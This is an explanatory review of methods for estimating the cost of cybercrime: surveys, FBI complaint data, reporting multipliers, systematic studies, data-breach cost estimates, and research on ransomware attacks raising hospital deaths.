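For scams, the average loss is six times the median, and one respondent's reported loss of €30,000 accounts for much of the gap. Riek and colleagues warn that averages like this risk overstating the cost of cybercrime. Such averages certainly overstate what a typical victim loses, but a total is the number of victims multiplied by the average loss. Using the median instead would leave out most of the effect of large losses and cut the total for scams by more than 80%, even if the €30,000 answer was true. Publishing the median shows readers how sensitive the average is to large losses, but it doesn't provide a better total.

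Riek and colleagues asked each victim only about the worst incident and estimated the others from typical values for the same crime, which they think makes their totals somewhat too high. Respondents also had to remember events from up to five years earlier. These are reasonable compromises in a telephone survey, where people will answer only so many questions, and readers can see from the published method where they matter.

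Herley later helped run a survey himself, which produced the card-fraud figures given earlier. Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 11,953 Americans, though Lukosiute and colleagues put the number of adults at about 10,000. The questions described six crimes in plain language, so respondents didn't need to know terms like "advance fee fraud". Breen and colleagues published the medians and the 10th and 90th percentiles of losses, and released the averages with their code. They also tested a technique from research on physical crime, asking respondents about people they know as well as about themselves.

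This survey is much better than the ones Florêncio and Herley criticized, but it still has to measure losses that are rare and unequal. Its finding that 1.08% of adults had lost money to bank or card fraud corresponds to about 130 respondents. If their losses followed the Pareto distribution above, a sample that small would have a more than one in four chance of missing the largest 1% of losses. Each respondent represents nearly 22,000 American adults, so one false claim of $50,000 would add about $1.1 billion to an estimate of roughly $10 billion for this crime.

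The six crimes also don't include investment scams, now the category with the largest losses in the FBI's records. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the six made up about 30% of complaints about cybercrime against individuals in 2019 and only 14% in 2024. The survey alone therefore can't provide a total for individuals' losses, and Lukosiute and colleagues used complaint data to fill in the rest.

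### What the FBI counts

Complaint counts avoid the scaling from sample to population that makes surveys so sensitive to individual answers. If someone falsely reports a $25,000 loss to IC3, the recorded total rises by $25,000, not by the $1 billion that the same answer could add to a survey estimate. The count can also include many more large losses than any survey would find, if the victims report them.

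IC3 takes complaints from individuals and businesses about everything from romance scams to hacking. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* recorded losses of $16.6 billion. Around 256,000 of that year's nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss of money, with an average loss of about $65,000 each. In 2025, complaints rose by 17% to 1,008,597 and recorded losses rose by 26% to $20.877 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The increase in losses could reflect more crime, larger thefts or victims' greater willingness to complain, and the total alone doesn't show which.

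IC3 mostly covers the United States, though about 15% of complaints in 2024 gave a foreign address. It appears to count only direct losses, since its form asks for details of transactions. That excludes security spending and the ransomware repairs mentioned earlier. But the boundary is not entirely clear. Lukosiute and colleagues point to the $364 million IC3 recorded for business data breaches in 2024, although a breach need not involve paying a criminal. The money might be extortion payments, or some firms might have included their clean-up bills.

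Complaint totals don't reliably measure what victims lost in the end, because victims usually complain before they get any money back. An FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers has reported freezing or recovering about 70% of the funds in certain domestic cases of business email compromise. Those cases are a small part of the total, so the correction may be small, but nobody can calculate it without a record of later refunds and recoveries.

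### Allowing for victims who stay silent

Unreported crime is a far larger problem. Researchers allow for it by raising reported losses by a factor called the under-reporting multiplier. If half of all losses reach the authorities, the multiplier is two, and if a tenth do, it is ten. To turn an American figure into a global one, Lukosiute and colleagues also multiply by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP:

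World losses = reported losses × 3.8 ÷ share reported

The $20.877 billion for 2025 becomes $88 billion at a reporting rate of 90% and $793 billion at 10%. The same calculation for 2024 gave Lukosiute and colleagues a range of about $70 billion to $630 billion. They consider a 90% rate extreme, so the lower end is closer to a floor than to a plausible estimate. Researchers can't use the FBI's data to determine where in that ninefold range the total falls.

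Most evidence suggests that few victims file reports. The head of IC3 has said that its 2016 complaints represented only 10–12% of that year's American cybercrime victims, though the basis for this figure is unclear. Britain's National Crime Agency has estimated that around 14% of fraud is reported. Riek and colleagues cite one finding that only 8% of American identity theft victims reported the crime to the police, and another that only 2% of British businesses reported online crime. People seem more likely to say they would report a crime than to do so. In a European survey, 79% of consumers said they would report bank or card fraud.

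Surveys do measure reporting rates fairly well, because whether a victim went to the police is a yes-or-no question, and no single answer can outweigh thousands of others. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has put annual American losses at $148 billion. That is about seven times IC3's 2025 total, the ratio a 14% reporting rate would give. Scaled up by GDP, it would be about $560 billion worldwide.

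The share of victims who report can differ from the share of losses reported. Suppose 1,000 people lose $1,000 each and ten people lose $200,000 each, for a total of $3 million. If 8% of the first group and half of the second complain, the authorities hear from 85 victims, who lost $1.08 million between them. A researcher who knows that only 8.4% of victims complained will multiply the reported losses by about 12 and estimate $12.8 million, more than four times the true total. The correct multiplier is 2.8, because 36% of the money was reported.

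Lukosiute and colleagues think it plausible that people with larger losses are more likely to complain, which would make a tenfold multiplier too high. But companies could be less likely to report serious attacks, because they have more to fear from the publicity, and people who gave their savings to a stranger could be too ashamed to admit it.

Reporting rates also vary by type of crime. *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys*, by Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, gives British estimates for 2019–20 that 13% of cyber-enabled frauds reached the authorities, but only 4% of computer misuse offences, such as hacking. Estimating total offences from these reports would mean multiplying the count by about eight for fraud and 25 for computer misuse, before accounting for the size of the losses.

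Comparing IC3's figures with the survey by Breen and colleagues suggests even larger differences. IC3 recorded $282 million in card and cheque fraud for 2025, while the survey implies about $10 billion a year in bank and card fraud, roughly 35 times as much. For goods that were paid for but never arrived, the survey implies just under $1 billion, about twice the $503 million that IC3 recorded under a slightly broader heading. The comparison is rough, because the survey took place in 2020 and the categories don't match exactly. But it is plausible that card fraud is reported to IC3 less often, since a cardholder who can get a refund from the bank has little reason to contact the FBI as well. Multiplying both IC3 figures by ten would give $2.8 billion for card fraud, less than a third of the survey's figure, and $5 billion for undelivered goods, about five times the survey's figure.

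## What do systematic studies find?

No single survey or complaint count covers every kind of online crime, so the more careful studies split the problem into parts and look for the best figure for each. The first of these studies arose from the dispute over Detica's £27 billion estimate. Sir Mark Welland, chief scientist at the UK Ministry of Defence, asked a group of academics to update a review of cybercrime statistics that four of them had written in 2008. The ministry wanted to know which figures were known, which could reasonably be estimated and which could only be guessed. Levi, one of the eight authors, describes the work as a relatively "quick and dirty" calculation to counterbalance the high guesses in circulation.

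### Sorting the crimes

In the resulting paper, Anderson and colleagues sorted crimes by how much they depend on computers. Tax and welfare fraud are old crimes that people now commit through online forms. Payment card fraud is also old, but the move online changed how criminals carry it out, so the researchers called it transitional. Fake antivirus software and phishing are new crimes that exist because of the internet. The researchers put botnets and other shared tools in a separate group, because the same infected computer can be used for several crimes, and adding its clean-up cost to each would count that cost more than once.

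For each crime, Anderson and his colleagues looked for what criminals earned, what victims lost, what society lost indirectly and what everyone spent on defence. They could rarely find all four. They gave no figures for industrial espionage and extortion, which made up most of Detica's total, because they found no reliable evidence on either. They also doubted the reasoning behind Detica's numbers. Nobody can steal a patent once its owner has filed it, for example, and Microsoft already let many outsiders, including the Chinese government, see the Windows source code under confidentiality agreements. Anderson recalled security salesmen telling his bank 25 years earlier that extortion was common. When the bank truthfully denied it, the salesmen replied that the bank wasn't allowed to admit it.

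If a study leaves out a cost because nobody can measure it, the study effectively counts that cost as zero, which must be too low. But readers can at least see the omission and fill in their own guess.

Anderson and colleagues also refused to publish a total, because it would have consisted mostly of their weakest estimates and they expected people to quote it without the caveats. Their estimates for the new crimes added up to about $170 million a year for the United Kingdom, less than the figure for online card fraud alone. The card fraud figure was much smaller than several much rougher estimates in the same table.

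### The bill per citizen

They gave their results per citizen instead, and only as orders of magnitude. The amounts below, which exclude telephone fraud, come from dividing their British figures by a population of about 63 million.

| Type of cost, UK | Annual amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | $13.9 billion | $220 |
| Card fraud | $463 million | $7 |
| Defence against card fraud, and business lost through fear of payment fraud | $2.4 billion | $38 |
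| New computer crimes | $114 million | $2 |
| Clean-up of infected computers, and general defence | $1.3 billion | $20 |

Tax evasion accounts for most of the first row. Its estimate is one of the less reliable ones, since government departments disagreed about it and some had reasons to exaggerate or understate it. Defence against tax and welfare fraud costs much less than the fraud itself, and simple measures can be very effective. The British tax authority sent a password by post to a taxpayer's recorded address before he could file online. In the United States, criminals could file with a stolen name and Social Security number, and the tax authority estimated that they obtained $5.2 billion in refunds on 1.5 million false returns in 2010.

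For payment fraud, the paper's abstract gives a cost of a few pounds, euros or dollars per citizen, while its conclusion gives a few tens. Both figures are consistent with the table if the lower one covers only what criminals took and the higher one also includes the cost of defence and lost business.

Estimates of lost business are largely guesswork. In one survey, 16% of people in the UK, or about ten million, said security worries kept them from banking online. An unofficial estimate put a bank's saving in support costs at $70 a year for each new online customer, which implies a total of $700 million a year. Anderson and colleagues called this figure highly uncertain, since some of those people might have avoided online banking anyway. They also assumed that a capable merchant turns away good orders worth 2% of its online sales for fear of fraud. On £50 billion of online shopping, that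 is £1 billion, or $1.6 billion.

In the 2012 paper, the new computer crimes together earned a couple of dollars per person. The "tens of cents" per person often given as their cost is the paper's figure for what a typical scam earned.

### Why defence costs more than the crime

Dividing the last row of the table by the one above it shows that other people spent about eleven dollars on clean-up and defence for every dollar criminals earned from the new computer crimes. Spam is an extreme case, with a ratio in the hundreds.

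Ordinary theft, unlike online crime, usually costs victims more than society spends on fighting it. Anderson and colleagues cite Canadian figures for 2003 in which crime cost victims $47 billion, while the justice system cost $13 billion and private defences $10 billion. They found that robbery is more like online crime, because the harm far exceeds what the criminal gains. In British figures for 2005, the average robber took £109 but caused £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress. Courts punish robbers, who frighten their victims, more harshly than burglars, who steal more. Online criminals, who do better if nobody notices them, get shorter sentences than either.

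One reason for the high ratio is that defence has to cover everybody. Every email user needs a spam filter, though only a few would buy the pills that spam advertises. Another is that victims and criminals usually live in different countries, so the police in either country have little incentive to act, and each firm has to protect itself.

We can be less confident in the ratio's exact size than in its direction, because about $1 billion of the $1.3 billion comes from two rough guesses. One is $500 million for users' spending on cleaning infected machines, which Anderson and colleagues scaled down from a 2007 American consumer survey they considered highly unreliable. The other is $500 million for firms' general defences, which they trusted only to an order of magnitude. The ratio would fall to seven if both guesses were double the true amounts, and rise to twenty if both were half.

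### What changed by 2019

Six of the eight authors repeated the study seven years later with three new colleagues. By then phones had replaced PCs as most people's main device and many services had moved to the cloud, but *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reported costs of the same orders of magnitude. Tax and welfare fraud still cost the typical citizen low hundreds of dollars a year, payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and the new computer crimes cost tens of cents. Defence against the platforms behind payment fraud and the new computer crimes cost tens of dollars.

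The mix of crimes had changed more than the overall pattern. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, but total payments had grown even faster, so fraud took a slightly smaller share. In his slides *Plus Ça Change*, co-author Clayton (2019) reports that fake antivirus software had almost disappeared while bogus technical support was growing rapidly. Fraud through hacked company switchboards had fallen from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion a year as phone calls got cheaper. Losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to almost $1.3 billion in 2018. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* adds that travel fraud had grown, while sales of counterfeit medicines and pirated software had declined.

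The claim that about half of all property crime is now online was a guess in 2012, but the authors considered that later victimisation surveys had established it. Clayton lists several. In Britain, people suffered 3.5 million frauds a year, about the same as the number of thefts. In France, 4% of the population experienced cybercrime, and in the United States 10% had an unauthorised debit in 2016. These surveys support the claim about the volume of crime fairly well, but they are weaker evidence on its value because most of them count victims rather than money. The two that measure money give very different figures, with losses of hundreds of dollars per person in Australia and €10 per person across six European countries. Clayton warns that the surveys have little consistency in their questions or methods.

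The finding that little had changed also depends on how crimes were grouped, as Woods (2023) pointed out in *Research Redux* on a cyber insurer's blog. Business email compromise could count as payment fraud or as a new computer crime. Losses from it reported to the FBI for 2018 come to about $4 per American, so counting it as a new computer crime would raise the total for that group from tens of cents to several dollars per person.

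Woods's other main criticism concerns ransomware, which the 2019 study put at "well over $10 million". The study relied on data that ended in 2017, including research that traced $16 million in cryptocurrency payments over two years. It allowed that total direct losses might be ten to a hundred times higher, but ransomware soon became far more common, and insurance claims reached billions of dollars. Woods notes that even $10 billion of ransomware losses would be only $30 per American. That would still have been enough to change the study's conclusion about new computer crimes. The academics had been right to reject Detica's extortion figure as unsupported, but the lack of evidence for large losses in 2012 did not mean that losses would stay small over the next decade.

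### Should people spend less on protection?

Both studies concluded that society should spend less on protection against cybercrime, such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on catching criminals. According to the 2012 figures, the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software, $1 billion on patching, $1 billion on banks' technical measures and $10 billion on firms' general defences. Police forces spent about $400 million, and doubling that would have cost less than 3% of the amount spent on protection. Anderson and colleagues also argued that a few gangs were behind many incidents. Three gangs had earned $97 million a year from fake antivirus software, and arresting them would have done more good than telling millions of people to be careful.

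But criminals earn little partly because of the defences. The studies measured what criminals made with spam filters and fraud checks in place, and nobody knows what they would make without them. In Anderson and colleagues' framework, defence is worth buying as long as an extra dollar spent reduces losses by at least a dollar. Applying that rule requires knowing how losses would change if spending fell a little, which a table of total spending and total losses does not show.

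Some of the supposed savings are also illusory, because people who stopped using antivirus software would probably have more cleaning up to do. Clean-up and firms' general defences are the joint largest costs attributed to infected computers.

Arrests are also hard to obtain. Anderson and colleagues blame the survival of the big spammers on insufficient cooperation from the Russian state, which more money for British detectives would not fix. Seizing the criminals' computers achieves little if they can be replaced cheaply. The paper puts the average price of infecting machines to order at about $50 per thousand, so the owner of a 20,000-machine botnet could rebuild it for $1,000. A firm that follows the advice and cuts its own security budget would save money but take on more risk, and it would depend on governments to secure arrests in other countries.

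Woods observes that cyber insurers independently followed the recommendation by investing more in teams that help clients after an attack than in subsidising antivirus software or firewalls. This is weaker support than it seems, because Anderson and colleagues meant catching and jailing criminals, while the insurers were paying for victims to recover. The case for better policing is still strong, since police spending was so small that even modest results would justify more of it. Neither study had the evidence needed to support spending less on prevention, and the growth of ransomware has made that advice harder to defend.

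### A total built from surveys

Lukosiute and colleagues added the costs up into a single total, which the Cambridge-led group had refused to do. Only seven of their 27 estimates came directly from the original sources. They produced the other 20 by scaling up narrower data with rough assumptions. For their own total of about $500 billion a year, they combined a British survey of businesses, the American survey of individuals by Breen and colleagues, and market research on security spending. Outside experts commented on the work, but it did not go through formal peer review, as GovAI states on its summary page, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*.

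The business part of the estimate is calculated by multiplication, starting from figures in the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey. In the 2025 edition, 43% of 2,180 businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year. About 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and their most disruptive incident cost an average of £8,260.

| Step | Factor | Result |
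|---|---|---|
| Worst incident, averaged over all businesses | 43% × 16% × £8,260 | £568, or about $726 |
| All incidents in the year | × 3 | $2,178 |
| All British businesses with employees | × 1.4 million | $3.0 billion |
| Public sector included | × 1.8 | $5.5 billion |
| Whole world | × 32 | $176 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues round this up to $200 billion. They label the last two scaling factors and the factor of three as subjective. The factor of three matters most. It accounts for a firm's other incidents, because the survey asks only for the cost of the worst one. If the others cost nothing, the factor is one and the world total is $59 billion. If they each cost as much as the worst, the factor is about 20, the average number of breaches among businesses that reported any, and the total is $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a number near the low end because a firm's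 worst incident probably accounts for much of its losses. That is a reasonable judgement, but the total is directly proportional to the factor chosen.

The factor of about 1.8 for the public sector looks too high. It is 1 ÷ 0.56, because government spending equals about 44% of British GDP, which leaves 56% for everyone else. But much of that spending goes on pensions and benefits, which households then spend in the private sector. If hospitals, schools and government offices account for a fifth of the economy, the factor is 1.25 and the world total falls to $122 billion.

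An error in the opposite direction could easily be larger. Fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees gave cost data, and some British companies have over 100,000 employees. A survey this small will usually miss the few companies with the most to lose. The government department that runs the survey warns against extrapolating from its cost figures for similar reasons. Lukosiute and colleagues extrapolated anyway because they wanted only an order of magnitude.

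### The coverage problem

For individuals, the starting point is the six crimes in the survey by Breen and colleagues. They cost the average American adult $49 a year, of which bank and card fraud accounts for $38. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust for inflation and then scale up to all American adults and to the world:

$49 × 1.25 × 267 million × 3.8 = $62 billion

This must be divided by the share of cybercrime against individuals that the six crimes represent, but the published calculation is inconsistent about that share. The table of inputs lists 14%, while the formula beneath it uses 30%. Using 14% gives $444 billion, and using 30% gives $207 billion. The result printed in the table is $240 billion, which would require a share of 26%. The headline figure of about $200 billion is consistent with the 30% share.

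The 30% share comes from FBI complaints for 2019, the year before the survey, so dividing by it gives roughly what individuals were losing then, in today's money. Dividing by 14%, the share for 2024, allows for the later boom in investment scams. This is arguably better for estimating current losses, assuming losses from the six original crimes have kept pace with inflation.

However, people rarely report card fraud to the FBI, so complaints understate the six crimes' share of the total, which would make both results too high. But investment scams cost far more per victim than most of the six crimes, so a share of complaints understates the scams' share of the money, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

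Estimates of what scam compounds earn provide a rough check. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied 370,000 to 500,000 forced workers by reported quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 a month, which gives $111–300 billion a year. They thought this was much too high, because bosses may set quotas that workers seldom meet, as a way to frighten them. A second estimate, based on the prices at which gangs ransom or sell workers, came to at most $35 billion. It assumes that a worker's price reflects what he will earn for the gang. They guess that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion. A United Nations report has put the income of such networks at $27–37 billion.

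Crimes outside the original six account for about $145 billion of the $207 billion, and about $380 billion of the $444 billion. The compounds run many of the scams that the survey left out, though many scammers work elsewhere. The compounds' estimated income is therefore more consistent with the lower figure, but it does not rule out the higher one.

### Defence spending and the range

Three market research firms estimated worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint. They did not know how much of that pays for repairs after an attack, which the business survey already covers, so they assumed half and counted the remaining $100 billion as spending on defence. The market research reports are too expensive for most outsiders to check.

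The unrounded parts add up to $483 billion with the 30% share and $720 billion with the 14% share. Both totals are well inside the 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the inconsistency matters more for the headline figure than for the interval. The interval is a judgement about how wrong the inputs could be, and an outline earlier in the same study gives a narrower range of $200–550 billion.

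Anderson and colleagues would object to adding up their 2012 table, but its worldwide figures, excluding tax fraud, welfare fraud and indirect costs, total about $45 billion, a little under a tenth of the later estimate. The world economy has grown by about half in dollar terms since then. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from investment scams and ransomware, which barely featured in 2012, and from what firms spend on recovering from attacks, which is included in a survey of businesses but mostly missing from a list of crimes.

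### Two government estimates

In 2018 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, estimated that malicious cyber activity had cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. It based the estimate on how share prices reacted to news of attacks. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 3% of its value after announcing a breach, while similar companies lose 1%. The extra 2%, or $200 million, is what investors think the breach will cost. This method includes lost customers and stolen designs, which are hard to price using surveys.

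Share prices move for many reasons, though, so it is hard to attribute a fall to one event. The method also works only for listed companies that suffer attacks bad enough to make the news. Lukosiute and colleagues, who included the Council's report among their 27 sources, list this bias towards severe cases as one of the method's main weaknesses.

British government figures show how much estimates can vary within one country. The Home Office put the cost of cybercrime at £1.1 billion for 2015–16, counting prevention, property loss and response, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021). Research that the government commissioned and published in late 2025 put the cost to businesses at £14.7 billion a year, or about 0.5% of GDP, by scaling up an average cost of almost £195,000 per significant attack to the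 whole country.

Those two numbers imply about 75,000 significant attacks a year. The Breaches Survey implies that about 96,000 businesses suffer a harmful breach, so the two sources give roughly similar frequencies but very different costs. Tripling the survey's average cost for the worst incident still gives only about £25,000 per affected business, an eighth of the figure in the commissioned research. Part of the gap must exist because "significant" excludes minor incidents, and part may exist because the survey missed some large companies.

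The American estimate is 0.3–0.6% of GDP, a range that includes the British estimate of 0.5%. The business part of the GovAI estimate is only about 0.15% of world GDP. The two government estimates are expected to be higher because they include indirect costs and put more weight on severe attacks. But if large companies bear most of the losses, as seems likely, $176 billion is more likely to be too low than too high.

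| Study | Annual result | Whose losses | What it counts | Year of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2012 | No total; orders of magnitude per citizen | UK and world | Fraud and hacking, with defence and some indirect costs; no espionage or extortion | Mostly 2010–11 |
| *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, 2019 | No total; same orders of magnitude | Typical citizen | Similar, with ransomware and business email compromise added | Up to 2018 |
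| Home Office, 2018 | £1.1 billion | UK | Prevention, property loss, response | 2015–16 |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2018 | $57–109 billion | US economy | Direct, response and indirect costs of attacks | 2016 |
| UK commissioned research, 2025 | £14.7 billion | UK businesses | Significant cyber attacks | Published 2025 |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, 2026 | About $500 billion | World | Fraud and hacking: direct, response and defence costs | About 2024, from surveys of 2020 and 2025 |

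## What does a breach cost, and who pays?

Estimates of the cost of a data breach, in which outsiders obtain records an organisation was supposed to protect, differ even more than the British figures for the average attack. The best-known figure is about $5 million per breach, but an academic study of thousands of incidents found a typical cost of less than $200,000.

### Five million dollars or two hundred thousand?

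The higher figure comes from an annual study by IBM, which sells security services, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. The researchers conducted interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026.

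Staff at each breached organisation estimate what it spent on detecting the breach, notifying people and dealing with the consequences, and how much business it lost. The researchers add up these costs for each organisation and average the totals. Ponemon recruits organisations that are willing to talk rather than drawing a random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for breached firms in general. Some of the 12% rise may come from a change in which organisations took part.

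Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, used records instead of interviews for *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016). He drew on a private dataset of 12,000 incidents from Advisen, a data company, according to Insurance Journal (2016). According to his abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the typical incident cost less than $200,000, about as much as the firm spent on IT security in a year and 0.4% of its annual revenue. Ponemon's average at the time, from a survey of 314 companies, was $3.5 million.

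Most of this gap comes from comparing an average with a median. In Romanosky's data, the median data breach cost $170,000 but the average was nearly $6 million, which is higher than Ponemon's average. Ponemon's average may be lower because its main figure leaves out breaches of more than a million records, while Romanosky's includes some enormous ones.

Firm size also affects the average cost. If $200,000 is 0.4% of a firm's revenue, the firm takes in about $50 million a year. At the same percentage, a breach would cost $4.99 million at a firm with annual revenue of about $1.25 billion. Costs probably don't rise in strict proportion to revenue, but a sample that leans towards large organisations, as Ponemon's does, will produce a higher average than one with many small firms.

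The two studies also count different things. Ponemon includes lost business, which staff have to guess. Romanosky counted costs such as investigation, notification, credit monitoring and legal action, according to Security Magazine. Only about 900 of his 12,000 incidents had a known cost, and those were the ones whose cost had become public. Leaving out small incidents that nobody reported makes the typical cost look too high, while leaving out expenses that firms never disclosed makes it look too low.

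Romanosky's median is the better guide for a mid-sized firm that wants to know what a breach will probably cost, but an insurer or a government adding up losses needs an average that includes the biggest breaches.

Some people adjust for a breach's size by using a cost per stolen record, but this greatly overestimates the cost of large breaches. Suppose a firm loses 30,000 records and spends $4.8 million, or $160 a record. In 2013 hackers took the personal information of 70 million customers of Target, the American retailer. At $160 each, that breach would have cost $11.2 billion, but Target reported expenses of about $292 million, or roughly $4 per customer. Investigators and lawyers cost much the same whether a thief took one million records or ten million, and a criminal with the details of 70 million people can't defraud most of them. The same rate is too low for very small breaches,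 since the loss of 100 records would come to $16,000, which might not cover the investigation.

Insurers have a more direct source, because they see the bills. Coalition, an American cyber insurer whose customers are mostly small and mid-sized businesses, reported an average loss of around $115,000 per claim for 2024 and nearly $300,000 for ransomware. The ransomware figure is more than thirty times the $9,000 per complaint in the FBI's records, which leave out repairs. Claims also miss some losses, since firms rarely claim for losses smaller than their deductible and policies seldom cover lost customers. But they suggest that a breach at an ordinary business costs hundreds of thousands of dollars at most, and usually less.

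### What investors think a breach costs

Customers who leave over several years are hard to count in any of these ways, but share prices should reflect their loss. The Council of Economic Advisers' method, known as an event study, depends on predicting how the share would have moved without the attack. Researchers use the months before the attack to work out how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract the predicted return from the actual return around the disclosure:

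Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift, and β is the percentage it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. If β is 1.2, α is close to zero and the market falls by 1% in the three days around the announcement, the predicted return is −1.2%. If the share actually falls by 4.2%, the abnormal return is −3%, or a loss of $150 million for a company worth $5 billion.

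*What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that firms lost an average of 1.1% of their market value after a breach of customers' personal data. Attacks seemed to have little impact unless the thieves took consumers' financial information. For a company worth $10 billion, 1.1% is $110 million, or 22 times IBM's estimate of the average cost of a breach.

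The published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, reports that shareholders lost much more than the attacks' out-of-pocket costs. In the researchers' model, if investors already understood a firm's risk of being hacked, an attack would not change their opinion of the firm, and its market value would fall only by the out-of-pocket cost. A larger drop suggests that investors have learned something bad about the firm, such as that its security was weaker than they thought. Part of the drop then corrects their earlier mistake, so the full drop overstates what the attack itself cost.

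Share prices are a poor guide to how long the damage lasts. If a share's unexplained movements are typically 2% a day, they will be about 3.5% over three days and more than 30% over a year. Averaging 100 attacks reduces the three-day noise to about 0.35%, small enough to detect a fall of 1.1%. Over a year, the noise in the average is still more than 3%, too large to tell whether share prices recovered from that fall. Kamiya and colleagues looked for longer effects in company accounts and found that sales growth slowed at large firms and retailers, and that investment fell in the short run.

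Investors may also misjudge how serious a breach is. *Data Breach Information, Hospital Financing, and Patient Outcomes* (Osborne, 2024), a doctoral student's working paper, examined 82 breaches at American hospitals. After a breach, the hospitals paid about 0.39 percentage points more interest on new bonds, which cost them over $2 million a year. Only hacks reduced hospitals' revenue, by about 6%, yet investors charged no more after a hack than after other breaches, which can be as minor as an employee's careless disclosure.

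### Bills that other people pay

A share price reflects only the costs that reach the company's owners. When a thief uses a stolen card number, the cardholder spends hours sorting it out, and the bank or a shop usually covers the loss. Estimates of fraud already include some of this money, so adding it to the cost of the breach would count it twice. Working out which breach caused which fraud is harder, since several companies may have lost the same person's details.

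Breaches can also harm customers in ways other than fraud. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish case in which a hacker stole psychotherapy notes and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. In Pennsylvania, hackers published nude clinical photographs of women with breast cancer. There is no invoice for these harms, or for the captivity of people forced to work in scam compounds.

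Trading partners can suffer as much as the firm that criminals attack. In 2024 ransomware hit Change Healthcare, which processes American health insurance claims. The attack exposed the personal information of more than 190 million people and left hospitals and clinics unable to bill for their work, according to McDill (2025), in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*. Some providers risked missing payroll. Much of the money was delayed rather than lost, so the total of unpaid bills overstates the damage, but providers still had to find cash in the meantime. Federal relief overpaid some providers and failed to reach hundreds of rural and unaffiliated hospitals.

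Taxpayers bear the whole cost when the victim is a public service. In May 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, locked 34 English hospital trusts out of their systems. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) valued the care those trusts failed to provide at £5.9 million. The health department estimated the cost at about £92 million, including £73 million for restoring data and systems. It also assumed some disruption outside hospitals, where Ghafur and colleagues had no data.

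### Do attacks on hospitals kill patients?

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studies what happens to patients when ransomware hits an American hospital. The effect was not obvious in advance, because health economists have found that a good deal of hospital treatment does patients no good. A hospital that provides less treatment for a week might therefore cause little harm.

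The researchers collected data on 74 attacks from 2016 to 2021, which affected 163 hospitals, or about 4% of the national total. They linked this data to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Patient numbers fell by about a fifth in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

Comparing patients who arrived during an attack with those who arrived earlier would be misleading, because hospitals under attack turn ambulances away and end up with a different mix of patients. The study therefore focused on people who were already in a hospital bed when the attack began. These patients are sicker than average, since anyone who recovers quickly has gone home. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack:

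Effect = (death rate of patients in hospital when the attack began − death rate of patients discharged in the previous five weeks) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at other hospitals

They used two comparison groups. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but outside the local area, since an attack might send extra patients to hospitals nearby. The second was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. The results below, from the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, are extra deaths in hospital per 100 patients, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

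| Comparison hospitals | All attacks | Without the two largest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 1.15 (−0.03 to 2.33) |
| Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) | 1.26 (0.14 to 2.38) |

About 3.7 in every 100 patients in the study died in hospital, so the increase is 34–38%. Allowing for patients' age, illnesses and treatment barely changed the estimate. Straw and colleagues report that this implies 69–76 extra deaths among Medicare patients over six years, about one a month. Their figures imply that roughly 5,400 patients were in hospital when an attack began, in which case the 95% intervals for all attacks allow for about 20 to 120 extra deaths.

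There are reasons to be cautious about the estimate of 69–76 deaths. In an earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used a broader group of hospitals in the same state and found an increase of only 0.77 deaths per 100 patients. If attacks had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 7% of the time. They also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, a measure that seems to include deaths in hospital. This measure may have been too noisy to show the effect, or attacks may have delayed the discharge of dying patients, who then died in hospital instead of at home or in a hospice. In that case, some of the 69–76 people would have died within weeks anyway.

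The toll could also be too low. It leaves out people who aren't in traditional Medicare, such as younger people and those with private plans, and patients who arrived during the attack. The death rate among those arriving patients rose by about half a percentage point in the working paper, but the mix of patients also changed, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, there were between 1.28 and 1.87 extra deaths per 100 patients already in hospital, according to the working paper.

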